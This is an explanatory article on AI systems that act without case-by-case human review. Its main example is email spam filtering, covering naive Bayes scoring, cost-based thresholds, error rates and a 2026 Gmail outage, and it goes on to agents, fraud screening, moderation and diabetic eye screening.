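# AI systems that do routine tasks without human supervision

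## What it means for AI to work without supervision

An artificial intelligence (AI) system works without supervision when it acts on a case and no person reviews that case. For example, a spam filter delivers each incoming message to the inbox or files it as spam, and nobody at the mail provider checks the decision first. More recently, companies have begun to sell AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs by operating other software. Some customers let these agents answer email or change program code with little or no human review.

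Human review means a person checks a system's decision or action before or after it takes effect. A system working without supervision lacks that check on individual cases, though people may still watch the totals, read complaints and repair the system when it fails. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a human formerly did. A machine can meet that definition even if a person approves every result, so an automated system is not necessarily unsupervised.

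In machine learning, "unsupervised learning" means training a model on examples that carry no labels. It has nothing to do with whether anyone checks the model's work later. Many spam filters are trained by supervised learning, using messages that people have marked as spam or as wanted, and then run with nobody reviewing what they do.

### Three systems in one inbox

Suppose an office manager has a mail account with a spam filter, a drafting assistant and an agent.

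The spam filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category. It labels each incoming message as spam or wanted, and the mail program puts the message in the matching folder. The filter makes only this one decision about each message.

Gmail, which has over 3 billion users according to BGR's *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI*, offers a drafting assistant called "Help me write". On November 10, 2026, Google began switching it on by default for adult users of Workspace, its office suite, as Alamo (2026) reported in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*. Even when the assistant is on by default, the user sends each message. The user types an instruction, the tool writes a draft, and the user can change the text before sending it, as Playtech.ro's *Gmail devine mai inteligent și pentru utilizatorii fără abonamente AI* (2026)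 explained. However, nothing makes the user read the draft carefully.

At the same time, Google switched on a second feature, which fits the scheme less well. Gmail now puts an AI summary at the top of long email threads without anyone approving it first. The summary doesn't send or delete anything, but Playtech.ro warned that it can misstate or omit details. An office manager who relies on a summary that leaves out a changed deadline could miss that deadline.

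Now suppose she tells the agent to clear the backlog. It opens the messages, looks up an order in the customer database, writes to a supplier and deletes the newsletters. If she has let it send and delete without asking her, the supplier may have the reply before she knows there was a question. If that reply accepts a price, the firm is already committed, whereas the same sentence drafted by the assistant would commit the firm only when she pressed "send".

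### What an agent adds

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Willison had earlier collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter, which suggests how loosely the word had been used.

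The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then asks to use one of them, perhaps to search the mailbox for an invoice number. The model cannot run the search itself, so a surrounding program, which developers call the harness, runs it and adds the result to the conversation. The model then makes its next request based on that result. Each such action through software, such as running a command or sending a message, is a tool call. The earlier steps stay in the conversation and serve as a short-term memory. This loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a finished output, an error and a cap on the number of turns among the common ones.

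OpenAI separates tools that fetch information, such as a web search or a database query, from tools that act, such as those for sending an email, updating a customer's record, or passing a customer's case to a human. (Agents can also serve as tools for other agents.) Escalation, or handing a doubtful case to a person, can therefore be a tool call, in which case it happens only if the model makes the call.

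A spam filter does not choose among tools or use the result of one step to pick the next. OpenAI explicitly excludes such classifiers from its definition of an agent, along with any application that contains a language model but does not let it control the sequence of work. A mail provider could therefore rebuild its filter around the most capable language model available, and the filter would still be a classifier if the model only returned a label.

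"Agent" also has an older, wider sense. In the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, so a filter that reads and moves mail arguably qualifies. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still found no agreed definition five months after Willison thought the matter nearly settled. Engineers disagree less than this suggests, since Anthropic defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act and called this compatible with Willison's definition. Willison observed that business people often mean something different, a replacement for an employee.

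*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency, which is how much a system can do, from autonomy, which is how much it does alone. In the paper's example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background with no user watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many powerful tools that keeps stopping to ask for its user's opinion has the reverse. A spam filter is like the calculator agent, since it runs entirely alone and the worst it can do to a message is put it in the wrong folder. This partly explains why people tolerate unsupervised spam filters, and why that tolerance is a poor guide to what they should accept from a system that can send and delete messages.

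### Degrees of human involvement

Human supervision of an AI agent can range from approving every action to never checking what it does. Under the strictest supervision, the agent waits for approval before each action. This was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at the time of the company's study, although users could turn the approvals off.

A looser arrangement lets the agent proceed while a person watches and can interrupt. The office manager watches the replies as the agent sends them and stops it when one looks wrong. This protects her only while she is watching, and she can't take back a reply sent before she reacts.

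She might instead check a sample afterwards. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 replies in a week, 20 of them wrong, and she reads 50 at random. On average, she will find one of the 20. Over several weeks, this gives her a fair estimate of how often the agent fails, but the other 19 wrong replies go uncorrected because they are among the 950 that no human reviewed.

With the loosest supervision, people respond only to complaints and alarms. Spam filters mostly run this way. A user who finds a wanted message in the spam folder moves it back, and engineers at the provider investigate if many such reports come in. This approach can miss errors that produce no complaint. A customer who gets a rude answer may well write in, but someone who never sees a message because it was filtered out has no reason to.

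Anthropic argues that stricter oversight is not always better. It says effective oversight means being in a position to step in when it matters, and that requiring humans to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in the answer. Its evidence on how users supervise also comes mostly from programming, where, as Anthropic acknowledges, people can test and review the output before they release it. The argument is weaker for a reply to a customer, which nobody can test and nobody can take back after it is sent.

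### Levels of automation

Engineers were ranking these arrangements long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its history with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens used it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which is still the usual reference. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. From level 7 up it acts without asking, and the levels differ in whether it tells the human afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

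The drafting assistant is at about level 5. The spam filter is near level 8, where the computer acts and informs the human only on request, because users can open the spam folder to see what it filtered.

The paper's larger contribution was to point out that a single number cannot describe how automated a task is. Parasuraman and his colleagues divided a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, carrying it out) and argued that designers can automate each to a different degree. Gmail's summaries are hard to rate with one number but fit this scheme, because they automate the analysis almost completely and leave both the decision and the action to the reader.

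Later scales follow the same general pattern. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, has four levels, from a system that cannot start anything without the user's confirmation to one it labels "human-out-of-the-loop". Feng and colleagues have five, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate all five using an agent with the same model, tools and user request, which is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. As operator, the user plans the research and calls on the agent for search terms or a summary. As approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or consent to a consequential step. As observer, the user can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

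Because the agent is otherwise identical at each level, Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent's autonomy is a choice its developers make, separate from its capability. Anthropic gives a slightly different account, in which the model, the user and the product together determine how much an agent does alone, partly because users change the settings as they grow used to it. In both accounts, a more capable model runs with less supervision only if somebody decides that it will.

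According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The claim is at least plausible if "fully autonomous" means that an agent handles broad, long jobs and no user can redirect it. It does not hold for automation in general, because narrow systems have decided individual cases on their own for decades. These labels do not establish how much freedom agents get in practice, which has to be measured.

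### Who answers for the system

People are still responsible for an AI system when nobody reviews its individual decisions. Nobody at a mail provider reads a message before the spam filter misfiles it, but the provider chose the filter, decides how strict it should be and employs staff to fix it.

Willison argues that an AI agent cannot stand in for an employee because it cannot take responsibility for its actions and learn from its mistakes, as a human can. He cites the rule in a 1979 IBM training slide that a computer must never make a management decision, because nobody can hold it accountable. Better models do not answer this objection, since it does not depend on what agents can do. But the objection shows only that a person or firm must answer for the outcome, as the mail provider already does for millions of decisions that none of its staff ever see. Cases where a single wrong decision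 does serious damage are harder, because an apology from the responsible party may then be worth little.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags as bad, such as a wanted message in the spam folder. A false negative is a bad case that it lets through, such as spam in the inbox. "Positive" here means only that the filter flagged the case.

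Take ten messages, four of them spam and six wanted, and run three different filters over them.

| | Spam caught | Spam delivered (false negatives) | Wanted mail delivered | Wanted mail filed as spam (false positives) | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| Filter B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| Filter C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 of 10 |

All three filters have an accuracy of 80 percent, meaning they sort 80 percent of all messages correctly, but they are not equally good for the person receiving the mail. With Filter B, she spends a few seconds deleting two advertisements. Filter C blocks the advertisements but hides two messages she wanted, one of which might be a job offer.

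Accuracy misleads even more when one category is rare. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of the company's machine-learning course, gives the example of a mailbox in which only 0.01 percent of messages are spam. A filter that let every message through would classify 99.99 percent of them correctly but catch no spam.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" apply to any yes-or-no decision in an agent's work, including the decision to stop and ask. They don't cover all of an agent's errors, since a reply can go wrong in more ways than a label can. If the agent is looking for actions that need approval, asking the office manager a needless question is a false positive, and sending a message it should have shown her first is a false negative. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In a spam filter, the balance depends on the threshold, the score above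 which the filter treats a message as spam.

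## How a spam filter works without anyone reading the mail

A spam filter gathers evidence about a message, turns it into a score and files the message as spam if the score is above a threshold. This usually takes seconds. In May 2026 Virus Bulletin, a company that tests security products, sent the same stream of mail through eleven filters. Răileanu and Luca (2026) reported in *VBSpam email security comparative review* that nine of them took no more than 30 seconds to deliver at least 95 percent of the wanted messages they let through.

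### From arrival to folder

Suppose an email titled "Purchase order" reaches the office manager's mail provider, apparently from a supplier. Anyone can put a false sender address on an email, so the provider first checks whether the message came from the supplier's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. It uses three standards to do this. Under SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can verify. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender address the reader sees, and it lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine mail that fails.

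The checks establish where a message came from, and a dishonest message can pass all of them. One that did, in Răileanu and Luca's test, was a short, businesslike note with an attached Word file named Purchase_Order.docx. A link in the file led to a phishing page, designed to trick people into giving away passwords. The attacker had probably taken over a real company's Microsoft 365 account, so the mail did come from that company's domain, and Microsoft's own filter rated it unlikely to be spam. Another attacker used Jira, a system that companies use to track support requests, to send phishing text inside a genuine notification with a valid signature.

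The provider also checks the sender's reputation, which depends on what happened to earlier mail from the same domain or server. Some of this information comes from spam traps, which are unused addresses that were never signed up for anything. A sender whose mail arrives there has probably bought its address list or harvested it from websites, so its reputation suffers. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site on computer crime, quoted a man from the domain-reputation business who said that his side doesn't care whether a message that lands in the traps is political or advertises Viagra.

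His remark was part of a dispute about whether filters discriminate against Republican campaign mail. The US Federal Trade Commission had cited a 2022 study in a letter to Google's chief executive. The study found that Gmail marked more Republican than Democratic messages as spam, but also that other providers caught more Democratic mail. Krebs on Security calls the study debunked. If reputation explains such differences, a filter can treat two parties unequally without anyone choosing to, because one party is more careless with its mailing lists.

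Finally, the filter examines the message itself. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) was probably the first academic paper on spam filters that learn from examples. Its filter used the words of each message, about 35 suspicious phrases such as "be over 21", and about 20 other features, including the share of symbols in the subject line and whether the message arrived at night. In a test on 251 messages, the filter caught 94.3 percent of the junk using the words alone. With the phrases and other features added, it caught 98.3 percent and misfiled no wanted mail.

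Some of these clues have become less reliable. In 1998 an attachment counted in a message's favour because junk mail rarely had one, but the purchase-order attack of 2026 depended on its attachment. A filter that never received new examples would still treat an attachment as a sign of legitimate mail.

### Scoring a message by its words

Large providers now use neural networks for at least part of the scoring. Gmail had one by July 2015, when Google product manager Somanchi (2015) described it on the official Gmail blog as a way to catch spam that could pass for wanted mail. Sahami and colleagues used naive Bayes, a simpler method that a person can work through by hand.

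Take 1,000 old messages that people have already sorted, 400 of them spam and 600 wanted. The filter counts how many messages of each kind contain a given word. (The numbers here are invented.)

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of wanted mail with the word | Spam share divided by wanted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "winner" | 80 of 400 (20%) | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 40 |
| "free" | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 6 |
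| "meeting" | 4 of 400 (1%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 0.05 |

Before the filter looks at any words, the odds that a new message is spam are 400 to 600, or about 0.67. For each word, the filter then multiplies the odds by the number in the last column. For a message containing "winner" and "free", the odds become 0.67 × 40 × 6, or about 160 to 1. That is a probability of 160/161, or 99.4 percent.

If the message also contains "meeting", the odds that it is spam fall to 160 × 0.05, or 8 to 1, and the probability falls to 8/9, or 88.9 percent.

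Written as probabilities, the same calculation for two words is:

P(spam | words) = P(spam) × P(word 1 | spam) × P(word 2 | spam) ÷ [P(spam) × P(word 1 | spam) × P(word 2 | spam) + P(wanted) × P(word 1 | wanted) × P(word 2 | wanted)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(word 1 | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the first word. For "winner" and "free", the formula gives 0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.00015), which is again 99.4 percent. The full method also accounts for absent words, which this example leaves out.

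The method is "naive" because it wrongly treats the words as independent of each other within each kind of mail. Spam that announces a winner is also more likely to offer something free, so multiplying by both numbers partly counts the same evidence twice and pushes the probability too close to 0 or 1. Sahami and colleagues knew this and did not think their probabilities were very accurate, but after looking at the values the filter produced, they judged that a very high threshold would still work.

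Even with this flaw, naive Bayes improved on the keyword filters of the time, which looked for words and phrases on a fixed list. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) pointed out that the listed words also occur in legitimate mail. Press releases, for example, look a lot like spam, but journalists need them. A filter that only counts bad words can't count good ones in a message's favor, as the example did with "meeting". *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* tested both methods on personal email. The keyword filter caught 53 percent of the spam. At most of the settings tried, naive Bayes caught more spam and blocked less wanted mail.

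### Deriving the threshold from costs

Somebody has to choose the score at which the filter hides a message, and that choice depends on how bad it is to hide a legitimate message compared with letting spam through.

Let the cost of admitting one spam message to the inbox be 1, and let the cost of losing one wanted message be L. If the probability that a message is spam is p, then delivering it has an expected cost of p. Filing it as spam has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, because 1 − p is the probability that the message was wanted. Filing it is the cheaper choice when

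(1 − p) × L < p,

which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L).

If the two errors are equally bad, L is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If losing a wanted message is nine times as bad as letting spam through, L is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.999.

| Message | Probability of spam | L = 1 (threshold 0.5) | L = 9 (threshold 0.9) | L = 999 (threshold 0.999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
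| "winner", "free" | 0.994 | Spam folder | Spam folder | Inbox |
| "winner", "free", "meeting" | 0.889 | Spam folder | Inbox | Inbox |

A filter like this has no third option for doubtful cases, such as asking a person. If the threshold is 0.9, a message that scores 0.889 goes to the inbox just like one that scores 0.001.

In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) based L on what happens to a message after the filter blocks it. If the system deletes the message, L should be very high, and they used 999, which matches the 99.9 percent threshold in Sahami and colleagues' paper. They also considered a system that returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, with the answer to a riddle such as the capital of France to keep out robots. Resending a message is more trouble than deleting a piece of spam,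 so they set L at 9. L could be 1 if the recipient doesn't mind putting senders to this trouble.

One test ran a naive Bayes filter on 2,893 messages, of which 481 were spam and the rest came from a mailing list for linguists. The filter was set to treat blocking a legitimate message as L times worse than letting spam through. In the best configurations, it caught 83 percent of the spam at L = 1, 78 percent at L = 9 and 63 percent at L = 999. Linguists' mail covers fewer topics than most people's, which probably made the spam easier to tell from legitimate messages.

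The 63 percent result at L = 999 was fragile, because the filter beat no filter only when it used exactly 300 words as evidence and learned from the whole training set. At other settings it blocked at least one wanted message. That mistake counted as much as letting through 999 pieces of spam, so it would have outweighed the benefit of catching all 481. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted what it blocked, but was clearly useful with a safety net.

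The spam folder is a safety net because the user can still recover a misfiled message. Much of the case for letting a filter work unsupervised depends on this. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a related paper, uses a lower L for a filter that only flags suspected spam and leaves it in the mailbox. An email agent with permission to delete messages permanently would again require L = 999.

Using one value of L for everybody is still a crude assumption. Misfiling a newsletter does almost no harm, while misfiling a job offer that expires on Friday may be worse than a year of spam. The filter applies the same threshold to both unless someone designed it to do otherwise.

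Sahami and colleagues also tried their filter on one user's real mail for a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and misfiled three of 177 wanted ones. One of those was junk that a friend had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories that the user didn't consider important. The researchers argued that the user would have lost nothing of value. That may be true of this user's week, but at the same error rate of 1.7 percent, a busy person would lose a wanted message nearly every day.

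Commercial providers differ in how strict they make their filters. In SE Labs' *Email Security Services* (2022), a comparison by a British testing company, Google's business mail service let legitimate messages through reliably but detected fewer than half of the threats. Microsoft's much stricter filter blocked 97 percent of the threats but correctly identified only 73 percent of the legitimate mail, according to Microsoft (2022). Microsoft explained that the test concentrated on executives' accounts, for which it had set an enhanced level of protection. People therefore controlled how the filter treated those messages by choosing a setting before the mail arrived.

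### How spammers disguise words

A filter that learns from words gives spammers a reason to change the words. According to MCPmag, by 2003 they were already writing "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe" to get past keyword lists. A person can easily read these, but a program that compares strings of characters treats "V1agra" and "Viagra" as different words.

Later disguises use characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every letter and symbol in the world's writing systems. In *Gmail's AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years*, Amadeo (2023) examined a message from his own spam folder. The C in its subject line was a bold capital C meant for mathematical formulas, which looks like the ordinary letter but has a different number. The message also had a zero in place of the letter O in "C0NGRATULATIONS" and underscores in place of spaces. Nobody can list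 all such variants in advance, because each letter has many lookalikes and a spammer can combine them freely.

Google handles altered words with RETVec, a text encoder that turns words into numbers a classifier can work with. Many encoders look up words, or fragments of words, in a fixed vocabulary, so an altered word either has no entry or breaks into odd fragments. RETVec doesn't use a vocabulary (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, which gives 384 digits per word. A small neural network with about 230,000 adjustable values then condenses these into 256 numbers.

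The team trained this network to resist disguised spellings. They took words from 157 languages and made damaged copies by deleting, inserting, replacing and swapping characters, with up to four changes per word. They then trained the network to give each word and its damaged copies similar numbers. A classifier that has learned to treat "viagra" as a sign of spam will therefore tend to treat "v1agra" the same way, even if that spelling never appeared in its training.

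RETVec offers only partial protection against altered characters. Bursztein and colleagues tested classifiers that sort news articles by topic, using three programs that alter characters until the classifier makes a mistake. On 1,000 articles, the attacks succeeded 44.8 percent of the time against a classifier using RETVec and 71.3 percent of the time against one using SentencePiece, a common encoder that splits words into fragments. Results for spam may differ, because the test used news topics and a spammer usually can't query Gmail's filter repeatedly, as these programs query their target.

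In *Improving text classification* (2023), Google reported that using RETVec in Gmail's spam classifier improved the spam detection rate by 38 percent and reduced false positives by 19.4 percent. The 38 percent almost certainly refers to spam that the old model would have missed, since a filter that already catches nearly all spam cannot catch 38 percent more of it. The paper reports that the new model caught 38 percent of that missed spam, and that the share of all spam caught rose by about 0.51 percent. If that means percentage points, the old model missed about 1.3 percent of spam and the new one about 0.8 percent.

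This is a real gain, since 0.5 percent of a very large number of messages is a lot of spam, but it is much smaller than "38 percent" suggests. The paper's account of the Gmail test does not include the 19.4 percent figure for false positives. Bursztein and colleagues compared the two models at a fixed false positive rate of 0.80 percent, so that comparison could not show a fall in false positives. The 38 percent and 19.4 percent figures may come from different tests, and the only support for the 19.4 percent is Google's own statement.

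Google also reported that RETVec cut the classifier's use of the company's specialised AI chips by 83 percent. This reduction matters more here than in most software because a mail provider has to run the filter on every message that arrives, including the many that nobody will open.

### How often wanted mail goes missing

The most quoted figures on Gmail's accuracy come from Google and date from July 2015. Somanchi wrote then that spam made up less than 0.1 percent of the mail in an average Gmail inbox, and that "the amount of wanted mail landing in the spam folder" was under 0.05 percent. The second figure most naturally means that Gmail misfiled fewer than one wanted message in 2,000. It could also mean that wanted mail made up less than 0.05 percent of the spam folder, and the post did not describe a method that would settle which was meant.

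If the 0.05 percent is the share of wanted messages that the filter marks as spam, which is the natural reading, someone who gets 50 wanted messages a day (18,250 a year) would lose about nine a year to the spam folder, or roughly one every six weeks. Most of the nine would probably be messages she could do without.

Even if each of Gmail's 3 billion users received only one wanted message a day, a filter that misfiled 0.05 percent of them would misfile 1.5 million messages daily. To find those messages by hand, Google would have to employ people to read an impossible amount of private mail, nearly all of it correctly filed.

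Google does not seem to have published a newer figure for misfiled mail. In a September 2025 statement, *Gmail's protections are strong and effective*, Google said that it blocks more than 99.9 percent of phishing and malware attempts. It was denying false reports that it had sent all Gmail users an emergency warning, and it did not explain how it had measured the figure. The figure also does not count wanted mail that is blocked by mistake, so a filter could block 99.9 percent of attacks while hiding a great deal of wanted mail.

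One of the few independent tests of Gmail found much worse results. In SE Labs' *Email Security Services* (2024), Google Workspace Enterprise Plus, the version of Gmail for large organisations, detected 305 of 486 threats, or 63 percent. It scored 80 percent for its handling of legitimate mail. SE Labs' *Email Security Services Protection* (2024), a factsheet on the same test, gives the service scores of 89 percent on phishing and 50 percent on malware. It scored 18 percent on business email compromise, in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier, and 4 percent on social engineering, such as fake lottery wins and blackmail.

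These results conflict with Google's claims less than they appear to. The test consisted largely of targeted attacks, and SE Labs wrote the legitimate messages itself, so neither resembled ordinary mail. The 80 percent is also a share of points, not a direct count of misfiled mail, and a legitimate message sent to the junk folder loses fewer points than one the filter blocks outright.

Filters score poorly on impersonation. A provider can recognize mass spam partly by its volume, because the same text arrives at thousands of addresses. A single message that asks the office manager to pay a familiar supplier into a new account offers few such clues, and it may contain no link or attachment to inspect. Most of the evidence that filters work well without supervision comes from bulk mail, so it does not show that they can catch a careful fraud aimed at one person.

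The Virus Bulletin test of May 2026 is more recent and closer to ordinary mail, although it did not include Gmail. Răileanu and Luca sent each filter 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 wanted ones over 16 days. Nine of the eleven products caught more than 99 percent of the spam and misfiled none of the wanted messages. The other two were versions of Rspamd. The free open-source version caught 68 percent of the spam and misfiled 39 wanted messages (3.31 percent). The paid version caught 93 percent and misfiled two.

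The perfect scores may overstate how well the filters work. Companies could choose whether Virus Bulletin published their results, and half of the products in the test had their results kept private, so the published results may well be better than the rest. The test also included only 1,177 wanted messages. A filter that misfiles one wanted message in 2,000 would have a better than even chance of misfiling none of them. The test can therefore identify a poor filter, but it can't show whether a good one does better or worse than the rate Google claimed in 2015.

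Virus Bulletin penalizes spam filters more for misfiling wanted mail than for missing spam. A filter's score is the percentage of spam it catches minus five times the percentage of wanted mail it misfiles (newsletters count for less). Because the test contains far more spam than wanted mail, one misfiled message lowers the score about as much as 410 missed pieces of spam. In Virus Bulletin's December 2025 *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Coro's filter caught 99.758 percent of the spam but misfiled four wanted messages. It scored 97.884, just under the 98 required for certification. In May 2026 it misfiled none and passed.

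### Supervising the whole

People supervise a spam filter mainly by its results across many messages. The most familiar way they do this is by clicking "Report spam" or "Not spam". In Gmail, each click moves the message and also becomes a labelled example for training the filter, as Somanchi explained. Engineers can retrain the filter on these examples to keep up with changes in spam without writing new rules. Clicks can also adjust the filter to one person's taste, since people disagree about which newsletters are junk.

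A user who clicks "Not spam" has reviewed a message, but only because she happened to notice it, and only after the filter had acted. Nobody is responsible for checking the messages she ignores.

Providers also total the complaints by sender, which they can do without anyone reading the mail. Leave Me Alone, a vendor of email tools, relays Google's advice that senders should keep their daily rate of spam reports below 0.1 percent and avoid reaching 0.3 percent. For a newsletter that reaches 10,000 inboxes, those limits are 10 and 30 complaints.

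Senders can also check how the filter treats their mail. In 2015 Gmail introduced Postmaster Tools, which show high-volume senders their delivery errors, spam reports and reputation. A bank has a strong reason to investigate if its statements are going to spam, and it may notice the problem long before any customer does. These tools help large organisations more than someone who sends a single email to a stranger and never hears back.

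A provider can also correct a decision after delivery. Microsoft's Defender, for example, removes malicious messages that have already reached the inbox (Microsoft, 2026). By Microsoft's own figures, Defender accounted for an average of 96 percent of such removals from February to April 2026 among customers who also used another company's filter. Removal does not help a user who has already opened the message.

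Some of the supervision is also becoming automatic. Customers can ask Microsoft to review messages they think its filter misclassified. These were among the few messages that a person at the company was likely to read, but in November 2025 Microsoft introduced an AI grading system that reduces its reliance on manual review. Microsoft says the system gives faster and better answers, but its announcement included no error rate.

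### The Gmail failure of 24 January 2026

The filter can also stop working altogether, and people then have to fix it quickly. This happened to Gmail at 05:02 Pacific time on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and the disruption lasted 4 hours and 53 minutes. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) describes the incident.

The trouble began with a temporary error in one of the components that analyse incoming mail. When a request to such a component fails, the system automatically retries it, which is sensible if the failure is brief and isolated. This time the retries piled up and overloaded other components, whose failures set off still more retries. The original error passed, but the retries kept the spam-checking systems overloaded for hours.

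Gmail then could not fully check some of its mail. It delivered many of these messages with a banner warning that it had not scanned them for spam, unverified senders or harmful software. It could instead have held the mail until the filter recovered. Delivering it fits the reasoning behind the threshold, that losing a wanted message is worse than receiving an unwanted one. It also meant that recipients had to judge each marked message for themselves that morning.

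Automated monitoring alerted Google's engineers at 05:12, ten minutes after the failure began. They added computing capacity, including an emergency increase for a service that detects abuse, and switched off some functions to reduce the load. They also changed the retry mechanism to make fewer attempts, more slowly. The first notice on Google's public status page appeared at 08:34, about three and a half hours into the incident, and the disruption ended at 09:55.

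Google reported that no mail was lost and that delays were generally ten minutes or less. It did not say how many messages went out unscanned. To prevent a repeat, it promised better emergency controls, retry rules that don't flood the system, and a way to drop less important work first when the system is overloaded.

The incident shows how much a filter that needs no human review still depends on human work. Software detected the problem within minutes, but fixing it took engineers who were available before dawn on a Saturday and knew which parts of the system they could safely turn off. A small firm running its own filter would need engineers like them or have to accept a longer failure.

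### Mistakes that nobody reports

Monitoring caught the January failure because overloaded components produce errors that a machine can count. When a filter is running normally but files a job offer as spam, it produces no such error. Only the recipient can tell that the label is wrong, and she has to open the spam folder to find out.

Users have little reason to check the spam folder. Google engineer Czajka (2012) wrote in *Learn why a message ended up in your spam folder* that they should never have to look there, but announced that Gmail would show a short explanation on each spam message for those who did. Few people probably check the folder regularly, although good figures are hard to find. As a filter improves, checking becomes less worthwhile, so its remaining mistakes are likely to stay in the folder longer.

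User reports are lopsided because users notice delivered spam more easily than wanted messages that were misfiled. Suppose a filter delivers 1,000 pieces of spam and misfiles 1,000 wanted messages. Users might report 300 pieces of the spam but find and report only 50 of the misfiled messages. The provider would then receive six times as many reports of missed spam as of misfiled mail, although the filter made both errors equally often. If engineers retrained the filter on these reports without correcting for the difference, it would become stricter and hide more wanted mail, and most of the new mistakes would again go unreported.

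Engineers can correct for this if they know how many misfiled messages users overlook, but clicks don't reveal it. They could estimate the number directly by having people read a random sample of spam folders. At a rate of one misfiled message in 2,000, the readers would have to go through thousands of messages to find even a few errors. The readers would also need the users' consent, because they would be looking for private mail that the filter should have delivered.

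## Other tasks that run without review of each case

When nobody supervises a system case by case, the people affected by its errors are often the only ones who can report them, but they don't always notice them. A customer finds out at the till if her bank's fraud filter wrongly blocks her card, but someone whose spam filter hides a wanted message may never find out.

### Card payments and online posts

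Card-fraud screening works much like spam filtering. When someone pays by card, the bank that issued it receives the amount, the merchant and the place, and for online purchases often details of the device. A model compares these with how the card is normally used and returns a score in a fraction of a second. The bank then approves or declines the payment. If the score is doubtful, the bank can let the cardholder settle the case by confirming the payment with a code or in an app.

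Asking the customer is useful because fraud is rare. In an invented example, 500 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a model flags 80 percent of the fraudulent payments and only 0.2 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 400 fraudulent payments and about 2,000 honest ones, so five of every six flags would be wrong. Declining every flagged payment would annoy a lot of customers, but confirming a payment takes each of them only a few seconds.

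The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put card fraud at about 0.03 percent of the value of payments in the first half of 2023, or 3 cents in every 100 euros. This figure includes only the fraud that got through, and leaves out the other kind of error, honest payments that banks declined.

Large online platforms moderate posts in a similar way. A model scores the text, image or video, and the platform takes it down, limits its reach or leaves it up. Sometimes a human moderator reviews a doubtful post first. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post must give the user its reasons and send a copy to a public database. Each entry shows whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or made by a person.

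The database is good evidence that platforms make very large numbers of these decisions automatically, but poor evidence of how accurate they are, because an entry doesn't record whether the decision was right, only who or what made it. Platforms publish estimates of their own error rates, using methods they choose themselves. Successful appeals also point to errors, but many users never appeal. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but this can come too late, for example when the post announced a meeting that has already taken place.

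### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many don't get them.

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage. It was the first device the agency had allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that she does not and should be screened again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, the software gives no result, and the staff member takes them again or refers the patient.

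The FDA based its decision on a manufacturer-sponsored trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4 percent of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those who did not.

At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 95 of the 900 patients without the disease, so slightly more than half of the 182 referrals would be false alarms. A specialist examines each referred patient and discovers these mistakes, but the patients who were wrongly referred still have an unnecessary appointment and some worry.

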